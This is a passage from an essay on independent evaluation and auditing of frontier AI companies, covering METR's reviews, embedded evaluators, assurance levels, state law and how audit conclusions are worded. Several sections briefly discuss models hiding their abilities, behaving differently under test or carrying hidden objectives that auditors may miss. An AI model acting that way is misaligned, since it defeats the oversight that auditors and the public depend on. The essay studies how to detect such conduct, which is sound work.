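METR also commented on what Anthropic had redacted from its sabotage reports. It found the redactions reasonable in both reports, though it thought some information from one passage in the second could have been public. METR's review gives readers some protection, because an outsider who has seen the redacted text can say whether it matters. In 2025 METR reported that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were about how the models differed and how much computation had gone into them.

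For both 2026 reviews, however, Anthropic could veto publication altogether. METR described this as a feature of the pilot that it hoped to end. Anthropic would have found it hard to use the veto quietly, since METR was free to tell people that a review was under way. But anyone reading a review published under these terms should remember that Anthropic could have blocked a less favorable one.

### The proposal to put evaluators inside the company

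Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement in an essay on 12 September 2026. He wanted AI companies to slow down and outside evaluators to work inside them to verify it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment. Evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

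Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that this was "extremely naive". He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he expects evaluators who have a desk and go to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

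Chiodo's two points are in tension, since the best way to learn what employees know is to spend time with them. But an auditor can interview people without joining their social life, and a company can bring in new evaluators before the old ones settle in. In the first METR review, too little contact seems to have been the more immediate problem, since METR managed only one interview.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, though disclosure does not remove them.

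Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The objection seems right, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while an evaluator who is there by invitation can report a problem but not order anyone to fix it.

Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strong, because a public report on a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. Edwards's worry is harder to answer. She expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. A serious finding about a frontier model will often rest on something proprietary, so a company that removed a finding because it was unfavourable would rarely have to say so.

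### Five conditions for embedding

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five:

1. Evaluators are independent. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and pays them nothing that depends on their findings.
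2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
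5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they would benefit from better funding and access, but the conditions are still sensible. They cover payment and redaction more fully than friendship between evaluators and the developer's staff, which falls only under a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Having several organisations on site should help, because a team that has grown too close to its hosts risks embarrassment if another team finds what it missed.

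Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. That would combine METR's kind of review with the access needed to gather new evidence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

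Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic no longer has a veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

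In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and records, and researchers | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
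| What the company can keep out of the report | Some sensitive material | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

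Apollo's terms limit the value of talking to staff, which Chiodo considers the most important kind of access. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a safety test was skipped, Apollo may be unable to report this if there is no record of it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

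Transluce's redaction clause is much wider than the letter's third condition. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers most of what an embedded evaluator sees. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter still, because it would apply even if Transluce found serious deception in one.

As safeguards, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Disclosing these limits lets readers judge how much to trust a report that finds no problems, though it can't replace the missing evidence.

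METR's role at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the present terms may improve.

### Payment, and access as a form of payment

OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the pilot, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR's two sabotage reviews describe its access and timetable but not any fee. METR relies on donors and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. One developer's fee would therefore matter less to METR than to a small auditing firm.

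Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

Anthropic has proposed a legal framework to address the conflicts of interest that arise when developers pay their evaluators. The Decoder reports that it would require evaluators without financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

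An assignment system would also help with a conflict of interest that exists even when the company doesn't pay the evaluator. Evaluators of frontier models need access to do their work, and each company currently decides whom to invite and whether to invite them back. Transluce, for example, is assessing OpenAI while the details of its next, larger assessment are still open. Its reputation depends on being fair, but it also has reason not to annoy OpenAI. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and access would need the same protection.

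## Plans and mandates for auditing frontier AI developers

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports at Anthropic's invitation, and the two negotiated what METR could see and publish. Many people who do such reviews want regular audits to replace these one-off arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Since it was published in January, Illinois has passed a law that requires yearly audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The plan details what auditors need to see and how far readers can trust the results, but the White House promise does not define who counts as an auditor.

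### Why audit the whole company

Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and his co-authors want auditors to check a company's safety and security claims, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

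They argue that an audit of a single model can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

- The company runs other systems. An audit of its public chatbot won't cover a riskier version that staff use internally with fewer safeguards.
- The system changes. After the audit, engineers can give the same model a new tool or loosen a filter.
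- Safe parts combine badly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when it works as an agent and carries out a long series of steps.
- The weak point is elsewhere. A company can protect its public product well but its model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and its governance. Training a large model takes many chips, so records of their use can reveal a model the company never mentioned. Governance includes who approves a release and whether the company has a culture of cutting corners.

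This argument is convincing, but a wider audit makes it harder to reach an overall conclusion. An auditor may find good testing, weak security and a mediocre safety culture, and there is no standard way to combine these findings into one opinion about a company. Brundage and colleagues call for research on how to do so. Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and approve an organisation's procedures without noticing that one of its models is bad, a danger that also came up with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. An audit of a frontier developer therefore needs evidence about both its procedures and its models.

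### The four AI Assurance Levels

The plan sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can have in them. For example, a company might announce that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks running its own tests on the model, reads some internal documents, and takes the company's word for most other things. It might report that it found no evidence of the ability it tested for, though a more skilled tester might have brought it out. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They accept that some other professions would not call this an audit. Accountants, for instance, call a limited-assurance engagement a review.

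At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditor spends months on the work and relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and asks staff whether managers followed the release procedure. These checks could expose cherry-picked results or a skipped test, and might also have caught the miscount in Anthropic's survey of its employees. But the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

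At AAL-3, or high assurance, multiple auditors can examine anything in the company over several years. The company has to account for its computing power, so training a second, untested model would leave a gap in the records if it took enough computing. Someone other than the company pays for the audits, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Readers still have to trust that nobody has tampered with the monitoring.

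At AAL-4, or very high assurance, the auditors assume the company will take every opportunity to cheat. They make unannounced inspections, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to people who reveal hidden computing power. The idea comes from arms control, and its intended uses include checking an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
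|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, through an interface like a customer's; some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; logs, decision records and staff | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
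| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading if it had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for these two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

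The main obstacle is proving that nothing is missing from the evidence auditors see. For example, an auditor would struggle to show that no one had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switched off a safety feature. Auditors also need ways to test a model without exposing the company's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

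A more basic problem is that the paper infers how reliable an audit's conclusion will be from how much work each level requires of the auditor, and gives no error rate for any level. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to investigate whether a model is hiding its abilities, but the auditors in the AI Security Institute's auditing game did no better than guessing at that task. An auditor could therefore meet every AAL-2 requirement and still miss such a model.

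The plan includes two ways to find out how reliable audits are: measuring whether auditors who have the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. But according to the plan, no detailed and widely accepted criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, so two auditors could disagree about a company without either making a mistake.

### Lessons from financial auditing

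Companies already let financial auditors read some of their most sensitive records, which suggests that AI companies could open theirs too. Brundage and colleagues compare the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model to a set of financial statements. In this comparison, the developer's safeguards are like the internal controls that financial auditors test.

The plan would also keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, a lesson drawn from the auditing profession's failures. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could audit work it had helped design, and a critical report would have put both fees at risk.

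Stopping auditors from depending on a few large clients is harder. Independence rules elsewhere often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. The paper suggests that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

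Financial auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Honest mistakes are easier to find because nobody is hiding them, whereas someone committing fraud can prepare the records to mislead the auditor. Many people nevertheless believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, which the paper calls an "expectations gap". According to the paper, auditors of AI companies have two options. They can state openly that their work does not cover some kinds of deception, or they can get unusually deep access, test much more heavily, and be backed by strong penalties for misrepresentation.

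For now, this leaves a gap, because the people who most want an audit are often those who distrust the company, while AAL-1 and AAL-2 both assume that the company is broadly honest. Such audits won't settle whether a company is hiding something, but they can still be worth paying for because carelessness is probably much more common than conspiracy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection in the two-page document:

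1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The layers resemble those in other industries, and sending the auditor's report to a board committee is a good idea because executives could otherwise ignore it. However, the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

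Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing as a warning about self-policing. American regulators let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and internal surveys found that 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management. Two crashes then killed 346 people. The accord's outside auditors could guard against this kind of failure only if they are competent and free to report bad news.

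Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that the evaluators to whom they have already given internal access count as their external auditors.

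Desai is right about the gap, though her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that required accreditation. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could supply some of the missing definitions, but the companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

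| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

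The auditor arrives a month before the company must set its own minimum standards for its controls. The auditor could use that month for planning, but can't judge controls against standards that don't exist yet. The auditors also don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet its deadline by signing a contract in December and not receive a report for years.

### Illinois and other states

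Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois goes further by requiring an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act otherwise closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Regulators in those two states have to rely much more on developers' own reports.

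The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027 and its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and a later one as much as $3 million.

The main requirements of Illinois's AI safety bill apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and an auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit, much as Meta supplied definitions to Facebook's auditor.

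The Act specifies what a company's framework has to address. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, and risks from models the company uses internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

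A framework can address a subject without committing the company to much. For example, a developer could promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but not state what result would stop a release. An auditor could then confirm that the developer ran the tests and followed its framework, even if the results were alarming. ASB 018, the standard for DNA software, has the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that checking a company's claims has limited value when the claims are trivial. They propose that auditors also apply good industry practice.

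The Act also includes rules on access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. The publication rules are an important difference from the White House accord, under which auditors report to the company's board.

A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the threshold, and an AAL-2 audit could cost more than the fine for skipping it. Most companies would probably still comply, because breaking a safety law is embarrassing and the next fine could be three times as large. But the fines alone give them little reason to buy a thorough audit when a cheaper one would be enough.

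Other states are working on who the auditors should be. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures that California lawmakers passed in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered auditors from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

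The plan, the accord and the Illinois law compare as follows:

| | Plan by Brundage and colleagues | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Proposal | Voluntary promise | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| Who faces an audit | Developers no more than a year behind the state of the art | Six companies | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Against what | The company's claims and policies, the law, industry practice | Whether the company's controls work | The developer's own safety framework |
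| By whom | Independent experts, with stricter rules at higher levels | An undefined "auditor or evaluator" | An independent third party that the developer retains |
| With what access | Depends on the assurance level | Not among the December commitments | Subject to rules in the Act |
| Who sees the result | The board and sometimes regulators in full; the public in summary | The board committee | Subject to reporting and publication rules in the Act |

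### Whether to require audits before standards exist

Supporters of an early mandate argue that an auditing profession will not develop without customers. Brundage and colleagues point to consumer product testing, where strong demand eventually produced competent laboratories, but regulation was often needed to get every manufacturer to take part. Voluntary audits would also miss some developers. A company that sells to cautious businesses may want a good audit report, but Safe Superintelligence, for example, has not made selling products a priority, so it may have less reason to seek one.

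Auditors have to practise on real companies to develop their methods, but a company has little reason to open its records to someone who is still learning. If legislators wait for a mature method, they may act only after a disaster. The United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

The argument against mandates is that legislators may demand audits that nobody can yet do well. Brundage and colleagues, who want mandates eventually, warn against "asking the impossible, which encourages corner-cutting". Only a few specialist organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, can evaluate frontier models in depth. If every large developer needs a report by the same date, some will have to hire much less experienced firms. A poor report can be worse than none if it persuades a hospital or a government to trust a system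 it would otherwise have checked.

New York's hiring law has created a market for bias audits since 2023, which makes it a useful test of the claim that demand builds a profession. Auditors still calculated the central ratio in different ways, no one had settled the missing details, and the city did little to check the auditors' work. The EU had a related problem with its AI Act. It set deadlines before the technical standards were ready and then had to postpone those deadlines.

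A mandate can create a market for audits, but someone also has to write the criteria and inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest starting with government purchasing. A health or defence department could require an audit at a stated level before buying an AI service. This seems a sensible first step because it would create less demand all at once and give the buyer a direct reason to read the report.

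Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could get more work from audit requirements. Other co-authors work for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, and the paper recommends that governments require the frontier developers that supply them to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks. But the paper also proposes inspections of auditors and calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company, both of which would constrain firms like those its co-authors work for. Developers also have a financial interest, since they benefit from a cheap audit that they are likely to pass.

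Illinois's audit requirement starts almost 18 months after the law's signing, which is a reasonable compromise if people use the time well. If California's working groups finish their standards before 2028, auditors in Illinois could use parts of those standards. Otherwise the first reports may depend heavily on how much each developer chose to promise.

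## Stating what an audit can and cannot conclude

Suppose an auditor working under the Illinois law asks a chatbot 300 questions and gets no dangerous answers. She could write that the chatbot is safe, that it rarely gives dangerous answers, or that the version she tested gave none in 300 tests. Only the last statement follows directly from her evidence. "Rarely" is justified only if the 300 questions resemble the ones people really ask. "Safe" also covers matters she never tested, such as whether the chatbot leaks personal data.

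The wording of a conclusion is part of the audit method, just as the choice of sample is. To be useful, a conclusion has to apply beyond the cases the auditor examined. How far it can extend depends on how she chose the questions, graded the answers and identified the version of the system she tested. Most readers never see that work and act on the conclusion alone, so if the conclusion claims more than the work supports, the audit is faulty even if she ran every test correctly.

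### How accountants word an opinion

Accountants have detailed rules for stating what an audit can and cannot conclude. Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB requires a written report that identifies the criteria, the level of assurance and the work done. Where appropriate, the report must also describe significant "inherent limitations", which remain however well the auditor works. For example, an auditor who finds that a company's controls worked last year may need to add that they could fail next year.

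The wording of an auditor's conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor can write that in her opinion the company complied with a law in all material respects. With limited assurance, she writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" it did not comply, and adds that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. A reader who skims may treat the two conclusions alike.

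Some of IAASB's other rules would suit AI audits. An auditor may not report by a symbol, such as a badge on a website, unless a written report is readily available with it. An auditor who uses an outside expert keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, so an accounting firm that hired a red-teaming company couldn't blame that company for a wrong opinion. IAASB (2026) makes narrow amendments to the rules on outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

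Financial auditors also have standard ways to report problems and missing evidence, which IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor’s Report* sets out:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

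A problem is material if it could reasonably influence readers' decisions. Roughly, it is pervasive if it goes beyond particular items or affects a large share of the whole. The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps the same kinds of opinion.

An AI auditor could use the same scheme. Suppose she checks whether a developer tested all 12 of its models, as it promised. If the records for one minor model are missing, she can give a qualified opinion that the developer kept its promise "except for" the possible effects of the missing records. If she can't confirm that any of the tested versions are the ones customers use, she should disclaim an opinion. If the records show the developer skipped the tests on most of its models, she should give an adverse opinion.

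This would help readers see whether a company failed or the auditor could not tell. KPMG did not make this distinction when it gave TikTok a negative conclusion on its recommender settings for lack of evidence.

Financial auditors also have a procedure for companies that restrict an audit after it has started. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction, tells the board if management refuses, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If she can't get it, she qualifies her opinion or, if the gap could be pervasive, withdraws or disclaims an opinion. AI developers often set restrictions before the work begins, as OpenAI did when it barred Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. For limited assurance, the IAASB treats known restrictions as relevant to whether the auditor should accept the job.

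### The expectation gap

Even a carefully worded opinion can mislead readers who expect too much of it, and not only about fraud. IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements* describes the "expectation gap" as the difference between what users expect from an audit and what an audit is. The scandals it lists include Wirecard, a German company that filed for insolvency in 2020 after admitting that about $2.6 billion of its assets probably did not exist.

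ACCA, an international accountancy body, divides the gap into three parts, each of which has examples in AI auditing:

- The knowledge gap is the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do. Someone who takes a New York bias audit as proof that a hiring tool picks good candidates has fallen into it.
- The performance gap arises when auditors do not do what the rules require. Some New York auditors published impossible impact ratios above 1.
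- The evolution gap covers work that the public could reasonably want but the rules do not yet require. An audit based on random scores may satisfy New York's rules, so better rules would have to fix that.

Clear wording can close only the knowledge gap. CAQ (2021), which represents American auditing firms, told the IAASB that this gap is the most frequent cause of the wider expectation gap. That view is convenient for auditors. *The audit expectation gap* (ICAEW, 2021) reports that another respondent, Pensions & Investment Research Consultants, attacked the premise of the consultation and called for the consultation to be withdrawn. Some suspicion is fair, because explaining a weak audit more clearly does not improve the audit itself.

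Standard warnings have not closed the knowledge gap either. Under IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015), auditors must state that reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Several years later, IAASB was still consulting on the gap. Because the same warning appears in every report, readers can't use it to judge how much to doubt a particular one, though they can sometimes judge this from numbers.

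### What 300 clean tests rule out

If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the DNA mixtures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20. But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

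The calculation rests on four assumptions that often fail in practice:

- The tests are independent. If the 300 questions are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all the wordings pass or fail together, the auditor has only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%.
- The tests are a random sample of real use. This fails if customers ask things that testers did not think of, or if the model behaves differently under test.
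- The grader notices every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%.
- The system stays the same. After an update, the bound applies to a product that customers no longer use.

The bound also ignores how serious the failures are. Ten thousand rude answers and ten thousand lethal ones would give the same rate.

### The chance that a clean audit missed a flaw

Some flaws, such as a hidden objective, are lasting properties of a model that an auditor either finds or misses. Suppose 10% of models have such a flaw, and an audit catches it three times in four and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw, and auditors miss it in 25. The 900 sound models all pass, so 25 of the 925 models that pass, or 2.7%, have the flaw.

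The clean audit has cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2.7%, which is a real improvement. However, nobody knows either starting figure for frontier models. Measured detection rates vary enormously with the kind of flaw and how well the model hides it, and the result is sensitive to both figures:

| Models with the flaw | Flaws the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
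| 10% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 43% |

When flaws are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct accusations, but they barely change how reliable a clean result is. If the audit also wrongly flagged 20% of sound models, the chance that a model that passes is flawed would rise only from 2.7% to 3.4%.

A company can also choose which audit to publish. Suppose every company privately hires three auditors and publishes one clean report if it gets any. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a flawed model has a 58% chance of getting at least one clean report, and the chance that a model with a published clean report is flawed rises from 2.7% to 6%. Readers therefore need to know whether anyone else audited the same model.

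### Sound results that do not combine

Audits usually draw on several tests, but the combined results may not support one broad claim. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical legal example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from an application that has to find its own sources. These results do not show that nearly all reviewed memos are sound, because the first test supplied the relevant texts and the second measured only whether lawyers catch made-up citations.

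But suppose the application overlooks an important case on 20% of requests. The benchmark could not reveal this because it supplied the texts, and the study of the lawyers could not because it counted only made-up citations. Both original results would still be true, even though a fifth of the memos were defective.

Reynolds proposes comparing such results on five points: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In this example, the results differ on at least the first four. Listing these details side by side would probably be enough to expose many bad combinations of results.

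Results can match on all five points and still not combine. To put numbers on another of Reynolds's examples, suppose lawyers review 100 memos from each of two systems:

| | Defects before review | Defects the lawyers catch | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system, which overlooks cases | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Worse system, which invents citations | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Someone who applied that rate to the better system would expect one defect to remain, but five do. To avoid this error, an auditor would have to know that the two systems fail in different ways.

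Real companies have drawn similar unsupported conclusions. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, later tested two vendors' tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

An average can mislead in a similar way. Reynolds analyses data from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang in which irrelevant text typically changed a model's average benchmark score by less than one percentage point. Scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. An auditor who concluded from the average score that irrelevant text made almost no difference would be wrong about many of the answers.

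A financial auditor has to disclaim an opinion if the possible interaction of several uncertainties makes an overall judgement impossible, even when there is good evidence about each one. The IAASB expects this to be extremely rare. It could be much more common in audits of frontier developers, because those audits have to combine findings on models, security and safety culture.

Reynolds often prefers to test the final product directly, for instance by sampling the law firm's own reviewed memos. That supports a narrower claim but needs fewer assumptions. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use Reynolds's method reach better decisions, as Reynolds acknowledges.

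### Results that the audit software creates

An auditor can also word a finding carefully and still be wrong because the audit software is faulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined five safety benchmarks by editing their questions and measuring how two models' answers changed. Some edits, such as relabelling the answer options, should make no difference. Others change the substance of a question. The researchers' own software produced misleading results in five ways:

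1. Some edits never reached the model. On two benchmarks, the relabelling left every question exactly as it was, which would have made the models look perfectly stable.
2. The software could not read many answers. It extracted an answer from only 44% of one model's responses on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong.
3. The scoring contradicted the benchmark's purpose. One model's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but the software had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
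4. The error bars were unreliable because the software resampled original and edited questions separately, which broke the link between each pair.
5. The measure did not suit the benchmark. In one benchmark, a fair model should keep its answer when the question mentions a different demographic group, but the measure rewarded models that changed it.

A reader of the final numbers could not have noticed any of this. The researchers even introduced one fault while repairing another, and found it only by inspecting the scoring output. They propose six checks:

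| Check | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|
| Edits and answers get through | Confirm that fewer than 20% of edits leave the scored text unchanged and that the software can read at least 95% of answers |
| Better than guessing | Confirm that the model clearly beats a trivial strategy on the original questions |
| Enough change to compare | Report no ratio when the number on the bottom is close to zero |
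| Paired error bars | Keep each question together with its edited versions when estimating uncertainty |
| Stated expectation | Report whether a good model's answers should change or stay the same |
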